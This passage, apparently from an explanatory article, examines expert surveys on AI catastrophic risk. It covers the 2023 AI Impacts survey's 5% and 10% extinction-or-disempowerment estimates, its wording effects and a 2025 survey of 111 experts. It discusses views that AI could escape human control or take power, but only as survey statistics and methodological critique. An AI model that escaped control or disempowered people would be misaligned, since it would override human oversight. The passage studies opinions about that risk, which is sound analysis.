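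The gap narrowed when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low well-being. The worried group then put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so part of their disagreement was about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. The first question wouldn't have counted it as a catastrophe if people lived comfortably but had no influence. There were only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common either view is.

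### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, Grace's research group, of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 replies, from roughly 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

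The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference must come from the wording or from which respondents got each question. The same survey's forecasts of AI progress also varied with the wording. Respondents collectively put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

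The risk questions also combine extinction with disempowerment. Someone who fears a runaway machine and someone who expects people to hand over power gradually could both answer 10%, so the survey can't show how many researchers think intelligence leads to dominance. Respondents may also be more interested in the subject than those who didn't reply, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on politics or war.

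In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the arguments themselves and found that they tended towards one of two views, that AI is a tool people can control or that it is an agent they can't. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Such risks include many kinds of harm, so someone who thinks machine rule is absurd could still agree out of concern about biological weapons.

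Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to be the least familiar with ideas like it. Field suggests that anyone communicating the risks should begin by explaining the basic concepts. But people who find the danger far-fetched also have less reason to read about it, so their doubts may explain their unfamiliarity. The survey had 111 respondents and questioned them only once, so it can't show whether the doubts or the unfamiliarity came first.
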